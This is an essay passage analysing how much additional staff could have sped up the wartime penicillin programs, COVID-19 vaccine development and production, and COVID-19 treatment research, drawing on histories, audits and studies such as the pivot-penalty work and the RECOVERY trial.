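By late 1943 Chain and his colleague Edward Abraham had proposed that the core contained a beta-lactam, a ring of three carbon atoms and one nitrogen atom. Merck's chemists could not confirm this. A rival structure had the same atoms but a five-membered ring, called an oxazolone, in place of the beta-lactam. Both structures could account for many of the pieces, and chemists who preferred different structures would try different ways of building the molecule.

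X-ray crystallography had settled the question in favor of the beta-lactam structure by January 1945. This method determines the positions of atoms in a crystal from the pattern of X-rays the crystal scatters. Dorothy Crowfoot (later Hodgkin) led the work at Oxford. The X-ray chapter in Clarke's volume has only four authors, so a small group using a different method resolved a dispute that a far larger number of chemists had not.

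The crystallographers had to wait for crystals, which could be made only from fairly pure penicillin, and the mold was the only source of it. Squibb's chemists crystallized a penicillin salt in 1943. The synthesis program therefore depended on progress in the fermentation program it was meant to replace, and Gross and Sampat list the shortage of penicillin for testing as another reason the synthesis program failed. Additional chemists would have had to share the same small supply.

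### The four-membered ring

Penicillin was difficult to synthesize because of its beta-lactam ring, not its size. Its molecular weight is about 350, and chemists had already synthesized other molecules of that size. Carbon and nitrogen atoms normally form bonds at angles of roughly 110 to 120 degrees, but the beta-lactam ring has only four atoms, so its angles are close to 90. The resulting strain makes the ring open easily, and penicillin stops working when it does.

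To close the ring, chemists had to join a nitrogen atom to a carbon atom. They knew many ways to make this kind of bond, but the usual ones required heat or harsh chemicals that would also break the ring or make the atoms combine differently. Sheehan compared using these methods to "placing an anvil on top of a house of cards."

A synthesis is a series of reactions, and the final yield is the product of the yields of all the steps. Ten steps that each convert 80 percent of the material give a final yield of about 11 percent. If one step converts only 0.1 percent, the final yield cannot exceed 0.1 percent, even if the other nine are perfect. Chemists could therefore improve all the other steps in penicillin synthesis without getting much closer to a usable process.

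The chemists did make traces of the drug. In a report dated January 31, 1944, Merck's chemists described combining penicillamine with an oxazolone and getting a product that weakly killed bacteria. An Oxford group reported a similar result with a slightly different oxazolone two months later. Vincent du Vigneaud's group at Cornell then took much longer to show that such a product contained penicillin. According to Time, the group combined the two ingredients repeatedly under different conditions and built radioactive sulfur into the product to compare it with the natural drug. Du Vigneaud published the proof in 1946. It was a considerable achievement in chemistry, but the reaction produced too little penicillin for manufacturers to use.

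Adding chemists could still have helped if they were looking for a new kind of reaction. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one in a year (an invented figure), a thousand chemists would together have about a 10 percent chance, and two thousand would have about 18 percent. The marginal return would hardly have fallen, but it would have been very small. For chemists who only varied the temperature or the solvent in a reaction that could not work, it would have been close to zero. Most of the program's chemists were probably closer to the second case, because a wartime program that had promised a result in months had little reason to spend years developing general methods.

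### Sheehan's synthesis

After the war almost everyone except Sheehan gave up. He moved from Merck to MIT in 1946 and, according to his obituary in The Scientist, began work on penicillin in 1948. He had practically no competitors, partly because young academics needed quicker results to get tenure. He thought a rational synthesis was possible but would need techniques nobody yet had.

In 1957 Sheehan and Kenneth Henery-Logan reported the first complete planned synthesis of a penicillin, penicillin V. They closed the ring with dicyclohexylcarbodiimide (DCC), which Sheehan developed as a reagent for joining amino acids, according to Human Scholars' *John C. Sheehan*. DCC removes the water formed when an acid combines with an amine, and it works at room temperature without strong acid. The chemists could therefore build the rest of the molecule first and close the fragile ring at the end.

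Ten people working on Sheehan's synthesis for all nine years would have put in 90 person-years, about as much as a thousand chemists do in five weeks. The comparison is unfair to the wartime chemists in one respect, because Sheehan knew the structure from the start and had their results to work from, while they had only 11 months between the X-ray result and the end of government support in December 1945. But even if they had known the structure in 1943, they would still have needed a gentle way to close the ring. Sheehan took nine years with the structure known. A larger group might have been faster, but there is no good reason to think it would have needed only two years.

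### Growing more mold

Fermentation produced very little penicillin at first. In March 1942 doctors used half of the American supply on a single patient, and that June there was enough to treat about ten. The process then improved through several changes that different people could make separately.

The first was a better growth medium. The Department of Agriculture's laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, was looking for industrial uses for surplus corn products, including corn-steep liquor, the liquid left over from making cornstarch. Mailer and Mason report that adding it to the medium increased penicillin production tenfold. Researchers also tested other molds, and in 1943 they found a much more productive one on a cantaloupe in Peoria.

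Engineers meanwhile switched to deep fermentation, in which the mold grows throughout a large tank. The Oxford team had grown it on the surface of liquid in shallow vessels, so output depended on the liquid's surface area. Swann notes that the drug company Pfizer had been making citric acid from another mold by deep fermentation since 1923, so the fermentation program began with a version of the method it needed.

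These improvements multiplied one another. If a new medium raises output tenfold and a new mold doubles it, the two together raise it twentyfold, and either is useful without the other. The improvements were not fully independent, because a mold that does well on a shallow surface may do badly in a tank. But researchers could quickly tell whether a change had helped. Norman Heatley of the Oxford team had devised a simple test of how strongly a sample stopped bacteria from growing, so someone who raised the yield by 20 percent could detect the gain and keep the change. A chemist trying to synthesize penicillin whose ring failed to close learned much less about how near a working synthesis was.

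The table gives American production.

| Year | Output in one month (billions of units) | Output in the year (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0.01 | About 0.1 (estimate) |
| 1942 | 0.04 | About 0.5 (estimate) |
| 1943 | About 0.4 (May) | About 30 (estimate) |
| 1944 | 117.5 (June) | 1,633 |
| 1945 | Nearly 650 (June) | 7,952 |

The annual totals for 1944 and 1945 come from Mailer and Mason, and most of the monthly figures come from Gross and Sampat. The figure for May 1943 comes from Time's *Penicillin Production*, which reported in 1944 that plants had made 100 billion units that May, 250 times as much as a year earlier. The estimates for 1941 and 1942 are the monthly figures multiplied by 12.

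The total for 1943 is the least certain. Mailer and Mason give 231 billion units. Figures for the last months of that year range from 425 million units a month (Gross and Sampat) to nine billion a week (Short). The table's estimate assumes a constant percentage growth rate between May 1943 and May 1944.

A patient needed about a million units, so the output of 1945 could have treated nearly eight million people. Much of the increase came from building more plants, and by the end of the war there were 21. The fall in cost, from $20 to less than $1 per 100,000 units, is better evidence of technical progress. These figures do not show how much an additional microbiologist or engineer contributed, but people who joined the fermentation program at least had many useful things to do.

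### Whether the synthesis program was a mistake

Richards had reason to start the synthesis program, even though it failed. In 1941 nobody had found the cantaloupe mold, and fermentation might have stayed too expensive to supply an army. Chemists had already synthesized other natural substances of similar size, and success with penicillin would have let factories make a pure drug without depending on an unreliable mold. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, treat the two programs as deliberate redundancy, like the several methods of separating uranium. Few of the people involved could have done both jobs equally well, since fermentation mainly needed microbiologists and engineers, so keeping synthesis as a backup took fairly little away from fermentation.

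The government's synthesis program may also have slowed the expansion of fermentation. Some companies were allegedly slow to build fermentation plants because they feared that a successful synthesis would make the plants worthless. Output grew by nearly 60 percent a month between May 1943 and May 1944, so if this fear held the whole expansion back by one month, output throughout that year was over a third lower than it might have been. Nobody has shown that the delay was that long. Canceling the government's program might not have removed the fear, because several leading companies were already working on synthesis.

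The program's defenders can also point to later drugs. While working on his synthesis, Sheehan made 6-aminopenicillanic acid (6-APA), the core of penicillin without its side chain. Chemists can attach new side chains to it to make penicillins that work against different or resistant bacteria. Swann argues that wartime knowledge prepared the way for these semi-synthetic drugs. But Batchelor, Doyle and Nayler (1959), in *Synthesis of Penicillin*, reported finding 6-APA in penicillin fermentations, so the mold could supply the ring that was difficult to synthesize and chemists only had to add the side chains. The wartime chemists deserve some credit for this, since knowing penicillin's structure made 6-APA much easier to recognize, but the discovery came more than a decade too late for the war.

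Chemists who joined the synthesis program in 1942 were helping to insure against the failure of fermentation, but this argument for synthesis was much weaker by the middle of 1944. Fermentation plants were making more than 100 billion units a month, and Roger Adams, a chemist who advised the government on the program, had warned in April that synthesis was not "just around the corner." Even a good laboratory method found that summer would have needed a factory, which could hardly have produced much before the war ended. A chemist who joined in late 1944 could therefore contribute to chemistry but probably not to the supply of penicillin for wounded soldiers.

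## COVID-19 vaccine teams: small design groups and large trial and production staffs

Unlike the wartime penicillin chemists, the people who designed the first COVID-19 vaccines in January 2020 started with a working method. They knew which protein to copy and how to get human cells to make it. The fastest finished their design in two days. Testing the vaccines and producing them in quantity took most of the following year and far more people.

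### Three partnerships

In each of the three leading partnerships, a fairly small group designed the vaccine and a much larger organization helped test or produce it. Moderna, a company in Massachusetts, worked with the Vaccine Research Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). BioNTech, a German company, joined Pfizer. Researchers at the University of Oxford designed a third vaccine, and AstraZeneca took on manufacturing it at the end of April.

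Moderna and BioNTech used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries the instructions for making a protein. The Oxford group put the instructions into a harmless chimpanzee virus. With either method, the recipient's cells make the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to recognize that protein.

Moderna had about 830 employees at the end of 2019 and 1,300 by the time of its *2021 Proxy Statement* (2021). BioNTech had about 1,300 when the pandemic began. Pfizer had nearly 90,000 and AstraZeneca about 70,000, though most of them had other work. It is hard to say how many people designed each vaccine, but even 100 people at Moderna and NIH working only on the design for two days, which is probably far too high an estimate, would have put in 200 person-days, or less than one person-year.

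| 2020 | Moderna and NIH | BioNTech and Pfizer | Oxford and AstraZeneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| First volunteer received a dose | March 16 | April 23 | April 23 |
| Large trial began | July 27 | July 27 | Late May (Britain) |
| First efficacy result | November 16 | November 9 | November 23 |
| First emergency authorization | December 18 (United States) | December 2 (Britain) | December 30 (Britain) |

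Moderna gave its first dose 38 days before BioNTech and Oxford but had lost this lead by the summer. BioNTech and Pfizer began their large trial on the same day as Moderna and had a result a week sooner, possibly because their volunteers received the second dose after 21 days instead of 28. Oxford started its large British trial two months before the other two trials and finished last, partly because few people in Britain caught the virus that summer. If extra scientists had brought Moderna's first dose forward by another week, its authorization might not have come any sooner.

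### How Moderna spent 342 days

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the virus on January 11, 2020. According to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020), the company and NIH settled the vaccine's design on January 13 and completed the first batch for human use on February 7. The table covers the vaccine's progress from that batch through the large trial to its American authorization. NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, announced the large trial in *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020).

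| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of total | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the design | January 11–13 | 2 | Under 1% | Thinking |
| Making the first batch | January 13–February 7 | 25 | 7% | Production |
| Testing and releasing the batch | February 7–24 | 17 | 5% | Laboratory work |
| Preparing the first trial | February 24–March 16 | 21 | 6% | Regulators and trial staff |
| Early trials | March 16–July 27 | 133 | 39% | Waiting for immune responses, preparing the next trial |
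| Large trial | July 27–November 16 | 112 | 33% | Enrolling volunteers, waiting for some to catch the virus |
| Further follow-up and review | November 16–December 18 | 32 | 9% | Safety data and regulators |

More scientists could have shortened only a small part of this. Suppose they could have sped up the first three steps, which took 44 days. The usual sterility test takes 14 days because technicians must wait to see whether microbes grow. If Moderna used that test, an unlimited number of scientists could have saved at most 30 days, or 9 percent of the calendar. The serial share would have been 0.91, and the whole project could have gone at most 1.1 times as fast. Doubling the speed of the other 30 days of work would have saved about two weeks.

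A director who could also add trial staff, production workers and regulators could have tried to shorten much more of the schedule. The only steps that nobody could hurry were the 14-day sterility test and two waits for volunteers' bodies to respond. In the early trials, volunteers needed 28 days between doses and about two more weeks to develop a full immune response. For the large trial, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that regulators had about two months of follow-up on the typical volunteer after the second dose. Including the 28 days between doses, the wait in the large trial was about 89 days.

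These waits add up to 145 days, or 42 percent of the calendar. Of the other 197 days, scientists might have saved 30, and the remaining 167 depended on other people. With unlimited staff of every kind, the project could have gone at most 2.4 times as fast and ended in early June. That date is unrealistic because it assumes that 30,000 volunteers got their first dose on the same day, that regulators decided at once, and that enough volunteers caught the virus in time. But if added staff had only doubled the speed of the work done in those 197 days, they would have saved 14 weeks.

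### Why the design took two days

The designers could work quickly because researchers had already solved the hard problems. One was the shape of the spike protein, which changes when the virus fuses with a cell. Antibodies that recognize only the later shape are much less useful for preventing infection. In 2017 researchers studying MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease, reported that replacing two amino acids in the spike holds it in its original shape. Barney Graham's group at the Vaccine Research Center took part in that work. In January 2020 he and Moderna could make the same two changes to the new virus's spike as soon as they had its sequence.

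Delivering mRNA to cells was just as hard. Bare mRNA breaks down quickly and can cause inflammation. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to the molecule reduces the inflammation. Other researchers developed tiny shells of fat that protect the mRNA and carry it into cells.

Moderna had been working on mRNA medicines since 2010. It testified in *Hearing Before the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2021) that it could reuse most of the same technology for each new vaccine. Flagship Pioneering, the company's founding investor, lists earlier trials of Moderna's mRNA vaccines against influenza, Zika and cytomegalovirus. Moderna therefore already had a factory that could make small batches and people who had taken similar vaccines into trials.

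Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna's Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine* describes a planned rehearsal. Graham wanted to find out how long Moderna and NIH would need to respond to a new virus. Before the virus's sequence was public, Hamilton Bennett, who had managed Moderna's Zika vaccine, agreed that her team would start the rehearsal as soon as the sequence appeared. The team began work the following Monday.

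The other teams also relied on earlier research. The Oxford group had already tested a MERS vaccine that used the same chimpanzee virus, and BioNTech and Pfizer had been working together on an mRNA influenza vaccine since 2018. One company told GAO that it had more than ten earlier animal safety studies of vaccines made by the same method, so it considered a separate study of its COVID-19 vaccine unnecessary before going ahead.

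### Whether to count the earlier research

An estimate of the marginal return to hiring in January 2020 should exclude the earlier research on spike proteins and mRNA, because even a thousand new recruits could not have repeated ten years of experiments in a month. Money could attract people who had done that research, but most of them were already working on COVID-19. The short design stage is also poor evidence that a few scientists can do as much as many, because it relied on the earlier research. In a hypothetical case, a hundred researchers working for a decade would put in 1,000 person-years, compared with less than one for the design itself.

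A government setting research budgets before an emergency has good reason to count the experience that teams gain from earlier projects. Moderna's Zika vaccine took ten months, a company record at the time. Its COVID-19 vaccine went from a final design to a first dose in 63 days. If the two figures cover the same steps, Moderna had become about eight months faster, while adding any number of scientists in 2020 could have saved at most one month. Some of the difference came from urgency and money, but experience probably accounts for a good part of it.

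The return on earlier research is still hard to calculate, because governments and companies also paid for work on viruses that never caused a pandemic. In 2015 nobody knew that a coronavirus would cause the next one. A fair estimate would divide the benefit of the COVID-19 vaccines by the cost of all the research that might have been needed, including research that turned out to be unnecessary. The average return might well still be high, because each month of the pandemic cost so much.

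### Operation Warp Speed's six candidates

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defense departments, to speed up vaccine development and production. By the end of the year the departments had committed about $13 billion. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022) reports that one Defense Department civilian led the small group that chose and supported the vaccines, with the help of five program managers. Hall and Packard took part in the operation, so they had good access to such details but also a reason to present the operation favorably.

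The rest of the program was much larger. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) reports that the Defense Department had assigned 76 officials to the whole partnership by September 2021, and that hundreds of people from health agencies had worked on it. These figures exclude the companies' staff, who did most of the development and manufacturing.

The program supported six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. According to GAO, the program's leaders looked for good early data, a realistic chance of starting a large trial between July and November 2020, and the ability to make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Two of the technologies, mRNA and carrier viruses like Oxford's, had not yet produced a vaccine licensed in the United States. The third, injecting purified protein, was already used against hepatitis B.

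| Technology | Companies | Status at the end of January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Moderna; Pfizer and BioNTech | Both authorized for emergency use |
| Carrier virus | Janssen; AstraZeneca | Both in large trials |
| Purified protein | Novavax; Sanofi and GSK | Novavax in a large trial, Sanofi and GSK still in early trials |

The oldest of the three technologies came last, so a director who had backed only the safest choice would have waited longer. This is a good argument for parallel paths, but the six vaccines' chances of success were not independent. If each had a 40 percent chance (an invented figure), the chance that at least one worked would be 95 percent if all six were independent, but only 78 percent if the two vaccines using each technology always succeeded or failed together. All six also relied on the spike protein, so having several vaccines offered no protection if that was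 the wrong target.

The six companies needed little coordination with one another because each was developing its own vaccine, whereas the groups at Los Alamos were building parts of one product. Each company had its own government coordination team, which met with it daily in the fall of 2020. The companies competed for some of the same supplies, so government specialists listed the critical items that all six needed.

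Some coordination was still wasteful. Representatives of two companies told GAO that they had to give the same information several times to different agencies, or to different groups within one agency, and did not always know who made the decisions. GAO's auditors also could not find a valid critical path in the program's master schedule, which had hundreds of tasks. They examined a version from May 2021, after the first authorizations, so this finding does not prove that anyone lost time in 2020. The companies had their own plans and probably relied on those more.

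Operation Warp Speed's staff deserve less credit for Pfizer's vaccine, the first authorized, than for the others. Pfizer paid for its own research and development, so the date of its vaccine is not a measure of what the government's added staff achieved. The government did promise to buy doses if regulators authorized them, which may have encouraged Pfizer to expand production.

Adding more candidates would probably have saved little time. By the end of May 2020, developers around the world had started work on more than 120. A seventh American candidate would have been valuable if the first six had failed, but it would have needed factories, supplies and thousands of volunteers. Because the first two succeeded, a seventh could hardly have sped up the first authorization.

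### What trial staff could speed up

Trials offered many more ways to use extra people. Hall and Packard report that the program used an army support contract to help set up 61 trial sites. It prepared sites for all trial phases at once so that companies could move from one phase to the next with little delay. NIH lent research staff to several companies and helped them find sites and volunteers. Defense Department staff delivered protective equipment and installed trailers where clinics needed more room. Five large trials enrolled more than 160,000 people.

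Most of this work can be split among many people. A nurse in Texas can enroll a volunteer without consulting a nurse in Ohio. Moderna took 87 days to enroll 30,000 people, from July 27 to October 22. At a steady rate, half would have joined within about 43 days, or about 22 days with twice as many equally effective sites. Regulators could then have had two months of data on the typical volunteer three weeks sooner. The organizers also made the trials large because twice as many volunteers produce a given number of infections in roughly half the time.

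People who analyzed the data could save even more time. One company told GAO that it might normally take six months to review its phase 2 results before starting a large trial, but the review took three weeks for its COVID-19 vaccine. The difference is about 23 weeks, more than five times the most that extra scientists could have saved on Moderna's design and first batch.

It is not clear how much of the 23 weeks came from having more staff. Companies usually wait between phases partly to avoid spending money on a large trial of a vaccine that may fail. In 2020 governments took on much of that financial risk, and companies overlapped phases that normally follow one another. Employees may simply have put aside work on other drugs. But companies still needed enough statisticians and doctors to check the results and prepare the next trial in three weeks.

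Pfizer's experience also suggests that having many trial staff helped. Pfizer had run many large trials, and it and BioNTech started their large vaccine trial 95 days after their first dose. Moderna, which had never run a large trial, took 133 days. The comparison is not decisive, because Pfizer and BioNTech also combined their trial phases more closely, which may be why they started sooner.

### Factories and the people who knew how to run them

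Vaccinations depended on the supply of doses as well as on authorization. In its *Form 8-K* (2020), filed the day its vaccine was authorized, Moderna expected to deliver about 20 million doses to the US government by the end of December. It delivered about 17 million that year. By January 31, 2021, Moderna and Pfizer together had released 63.7 million of the 200 million doses they had agreed to supply by the end of March. If Moderna's authorization had come a month earlier, fewer doses would have been ready, so the number of people vaccinated by February might not have risen much.

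People who could speed up production were therefore very valuable. To meet the March deadline, the two companies had to release an average of 2.3 million doses a day in February and March. If added staff had made each release a week earlier, about 16 million more doses would have been available at any given time, enough for eight million people.

The companies and the government saved time by starting large-scale production while the trials were still running. This meant building or converting factories for vaccines that might not work. The US Army Corps of Engineers supported construction worth $1.2 billion, advised companies on how to shorten their building schedules, and worked with local governments on faster permits. Hall and Packard credit this work with cutting several schedules by months. They do not give the original schedules, so the saving is hard to check, but even one month would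 equal the most time that unlimited scientists could have saved on Moderna's design and first batch.

A few people could also help with supplies. One factory told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that were normally ready to ship within a week. The program placed six experienced military logisticians at important points in a supply chain with more than 90 sources. If one of them found a missing filter and got it delivered ten weeks sooner, that person might have saved a factory more time than a hundred extra production workers.

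Some of these savings left other people worse off. The government gave 18 supply contracts legal priority over other customers' orders, but this did not create more filters or glass vials. A vaccine company told GAO that its suppliers found priority orders could disrupt production. Using existing plants to fill vials with COVID-19 vaccine also left less capacity for other life-saving medicines. Even so, the vaccines were probably worth more than most of what they displaced.

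Skilled people were scarcest when companies moved production to a new plant. In this step, called technology transfer, people who know the process have to explain it to the new plant's staff, adapt it to different equipment, and make trial batches until the product is consistently good. The experts' time is a serious limit because someone teaching one plant cannot also teach another. One factory told GAO that it struggled to hire middle and senior managers to oversee safety and quality. These managers have to recognize what is going wrong in a process, which new graduates usually can't do.

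The government responded by bringing in people who already had the necessary skills. It sent 16 defense personnel to do quality control at two vaccine plants until the plants could hire their own staff, and the defense personnel were still there in January 2021. It also sped up visas for foreign technicians and engineers needed to install, test and certify equipment made abroad. Sixteen people is a small number for a program costing billions of dollars, which suggests that the marginal return to the right specialists was far above the average.

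Moderna grew so quickly that it probably had to spend time training new staff. In a 2020 letter to shareholders, its chief executive described many of its employees as "quite new." At least a third of the staff in early 2021 had joined since the end of 2019. The company still finished the vaccine in under a year, so the time spent on training did not cancel the benefit of hiring. It also used outside manufacturers, so it did not have to recruit every production worker itself.

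Mistakes in a new plant could waste large amounts of vaccine. Emergent BioSolutions, one of the program's manufacturing partners, made both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines at its factory in Baltimore. In March 2021 it emerged that workers there had contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, spoiling up to 15 million doses, about as many as Moderna delivered in all of 2020. Adding experienced quality staff might have prevented this, but adding untrained workers would not have.

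Scientists could also have increased the supply by studying the size of the dose. One company told GAO that the emergency left no time to find the smallest effective dose, so it chose one that was likely to work, even though it might be larger than necessary. If half the dose had protected people equally well, the same amount of active ingredient would have supplied twice as many doses. A separate team could have tested smaller doses during the main trial, but proving that they protected people equally well would have required many more volunteers.

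## COVID-19 research: what happened when scientists from other fields joined

Most of the people who designed the COVID-19 vaccines had worked on similar vaccines before. Hundreds of thousands of other scientists also began studying COVID-19, many of them from fields with little connection to viruses. Their papers provide far more data on newcomers than the records of any wartime laboratory, but these data mostly cover publications and citations rather than time saved.

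### Who joined

By August 1, 2021, 720,801 people had published on COVID-19, according to a count in Scopus, a database of scientific publications (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues, 2021, *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*). They made up more than 7 percent of everyone who had published on any subject since the start of 2020.

The table includes only authors with at least five full papers in their careers. It covers the busiest year for each older disease and the first year for COVID-19.

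| Disease | Year | Authors who published on it |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 2020 | 245,222 |
| HIV/AIDS | 2016 | 54,409 |
| Tuberculosis | 2016 | 28,274 |
| H1N1 influenza | 2011 | 13,983 |
| Zika | 2017 | 10,182 |
| Ebola | 2016 | 6,855 |

HIV/AIDS never gained more than 17,968 new authors in a year, so COVID-19 recruited nearly 14 times as many in its first.

Specialists in relevant fields were the most likely to join. By the summer of 2021, 37 percent of authors in emergency and critical care medicine had published on COVID-19, as had 32 percent of virologists. The share in physics and astronomy was only 1.7 percent, but that was 5,364 people. About 28 percent of those who published on COVID-19 did that work mainly in a subfield outside the three in which they had published most. For example, one expert on solar cells wrote about the spread of the disease among healthcare workers.

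These totals exaggerate the effort because someone who signed one letter to a journal counts the same as someone who studied the virus full time. More than a fifth of the publications were letters, notes or editorials. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that much of the COVID-19 literature, perhaps most of it, may be of low quality. They cite many surveys that assessed quality, but did not assess it themselves.

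### The pivot penalty

Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied what happens when researchers move away from their earlier work, in *The pivot penalty in research*, which Nature published in 2025. They compared the journals a new paper cites with the journals its author had cited before. Each set of references becomes a list of numbers, one for each journal, and the size of the move is

pivot = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

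where u is the list for the new paper and v is the list for the earlier ones. The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if no journal appears in both lists. Suppose an author used to take 80 percent of her references from one journal and 20 percent from a second. She then writes a paper that takes half its references from the first journal and half from a third. Her pivot is about 0.31. For inventors, the researchers used the technology classes of the patents cited instead of journals.

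Hill and colleagues studied 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. About 7 percent of the papers with the smallest pivots from earlier work were hits, compared with about 2 percent of those with the largest. For patents, the share fell from about 8 percent to about 4 percent. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

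Scientists who wrote COVID-19 papers had moved unusually far from their earlier work. Their papers were still well cited on average, because so many people were writing about the disease and citing each other. But as in other research, papers by scientists who had moved furthest had less impact than those by scientists who had stayed closer to their own subject.

Hill and colleagues still found a penalty for changing subjects when they compared papers by the same person. This comparison guards against the possibility that weaker scientists change subjects more often. They also found the penalty among scientists who had built on other people's findings that journals later retracted. The retractions gave these scientists a reason to move that had nothing to do with their own ability.

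A likely cause is the time and effort needed to learn a new field, which seems to affect students too. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examined applications to PhD programs at one large research university. Among students who enrolled, a change of discipline of average size was associated with a 10.7 percent lower graduation rate, and there was no reliable evidence that students who changed went on to make up for it with outstanding papers.

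Another possible cause is that readers in the new field don't know the newcomer and overlook good work. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) raises this possibility in a study of American scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues. Those who stayed closest to their old topics lost more funding after U.S.-China relations worsened, so changing topics may have been sensible even for scientists whose citations then fell. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of an earlier draft of the Hill paper thought it should have explored the benefits of pivoting more.

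Citation counts have a more basic weakness as a measure of usefulness in an emergency. They measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, but a hospital can change its treatment because of a paper without citing it. In March 2020 a French group reported that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus in a study of 36 patients. Other papers cited the study thousands of times, and the journal retracted it in 2024. Ioannidis and colleagues found that 30 of the 300 authors whose COVID-19 publications had the greatest citation impact were journalists or journal editors. Although the pivot penalty is good evidence that newcomers' papers interested other scientists less, it is a rather weak guide to how much the newcomers helped patients.

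It also does not mean that newcomers made things worse. Even if only 2 percent of their papers were hits, 10,000 papers would include 200 hits. Their marginal return would be low but positive, provided they did not use up anything that better-placed researchers needed. In treatment trials they did, because they enrolled patients whom those researchers needed for their own trials.

### Too many trials for the patients

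The most reliable way to find out whether a drug works is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets it. In a 2021 article, Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration counted roughly 2,900 arms, or groups of patients, in trials of COVID-19 treatments around the world. Only about 5 percent of the arms were both randomized and large enough to show whether the treatment worked. PharmTech (2021) also reports Woodcock's 5 percent, but as a share of some 400 trials, so the percentage is better established than the total.

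*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials* used a less strict standard and found a better result, judging 29.9 percent of early trials informative based on their design, their feasibility and whether they repeated other trials. COVID-19 researchers were not necessarily more careless than others. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* found some evidence that they used randomization and control groups more often than researchers running other trials, though the results were inconclusive overall.

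The typical trial was very small. The median was 101 participants across 251 randomized trials with published results, according to *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials*. If a drug reduces deaths among hospital patients from 25.7 percent with usual care to 22.9 percent, a trial needs about 3,700 patients in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. With 50 patients in each group, the chance is about 6 percent. A drug that did nothing would have a 5 percent chance, so a trial this small can barely distinguish a drug that saves lives from one that has no effect.

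Separate teams also competed for the same patients. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System* quotes Woodcock comparing the situation to "starvation in the midst of plenty." Major medical centers had more trials than they could fill, while patients elsewhere had no trial to join. If a region has 7,400 suitable patients, one trial that enrolls them all can probably settle whether a drug works, but if 74 teams enroll 100 each, none is likely to. A 75th team would have to take patients from the others, so adding it can reduce the number of questions answered.

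Researchers can sometimes make up for small trials afterwards by combining their results. But the trials must have tested the same treatment, had control groups and measured the same outcomes, and many of the small trials did not meet these conditions. Sacks and North (2021) calculated that if American researchers had combined the separate trials of each class of treatment into one from the start, that trial would have had over a 98 percent chance of detecting the reduction in deaths that the study considered.

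Many teams also chose the same drug. On June 8, 2020, 132 of the 562 randomized trials in the main American registry were testing hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. Three days earlier, researchers running a single large British trial had announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients.

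Some teams were too slow to find any patients. *External control arms* describes a survey of 516 randomized trials registered by April 9, 2020. By mid-October, 30 percent had not begun recruiting and only about 10 percent had reported results. Of the 14 investigators who explained why they had stopped, eight said there were too few cases left. Patients came in waves, and a team could miss the first wave while writing its own protocol.

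### RECOVERY

RECOVERY, the British trial that ruled out hydroxychloroquine, started with a conversation between two professors on a London bus, according to Gavi's *The inside story of Recovery*. The organizers needed hospitals to join one trial instead of starting their own, so they asked doctors and nurses to do very little beyond their normal work. The government's chief medical officers also urged hospitals to put patients into a few national trials.

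*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial enrolled its first patient on March 19, 2020, and had 11,303 patients from 176 hospitals by June 8. On June 16, 89 days after the trial began, the organizers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths.

This result came from comparing 2,104 patients assigned dexamethasone with 4,321 who received usual care alone. The usual-care group was twice as large because the organizers also compared several other treatments with it. RECOVERY therefore needed only one control group, whereas separate trials of four drugs would have needed four.

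Among patients on mechanical ventilators, 29 percent of those given dexamethasone died within 28 days, compared with 41 percent of those not given it. Among patients receiving oxygen without a ventilator, the death rate was 18 percent lower with the drug. Patients who needed neither did not benefit. *Efficacy and safety profile of corticosteroids and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs in COVID-19* reports that the death rate across all patients was 2.8 percentage points lower with the drug. A trial of 100 people would almost certainly miss an effect of that size.

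A Brazilian trial of the same drug enrolled 299 patients in intensive care, which made it larger than most. *Repurposed pharmacological agents for the potential treatment of COVID-19* reports that patients on dexamethasone spent 6.6 out of 28 days alive and off a ventilator, compared with 4.0 for those not on it. But the trial found no significant difference in deaths, so doctors would have learned little from it alone about whether the drug saves lives.

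*Dexamethasone for Inpatients With COVID-19 in a National Cohort* points out three weaknesses in RECOVERY: doctors knew who was getting the drug, there was no placebo, and the control group had a high death rate. The first two matter less when the outcome is death, which is hard to misjudge. The third is a good reason not to expect the same benefit in hospitals where fewer patients die.

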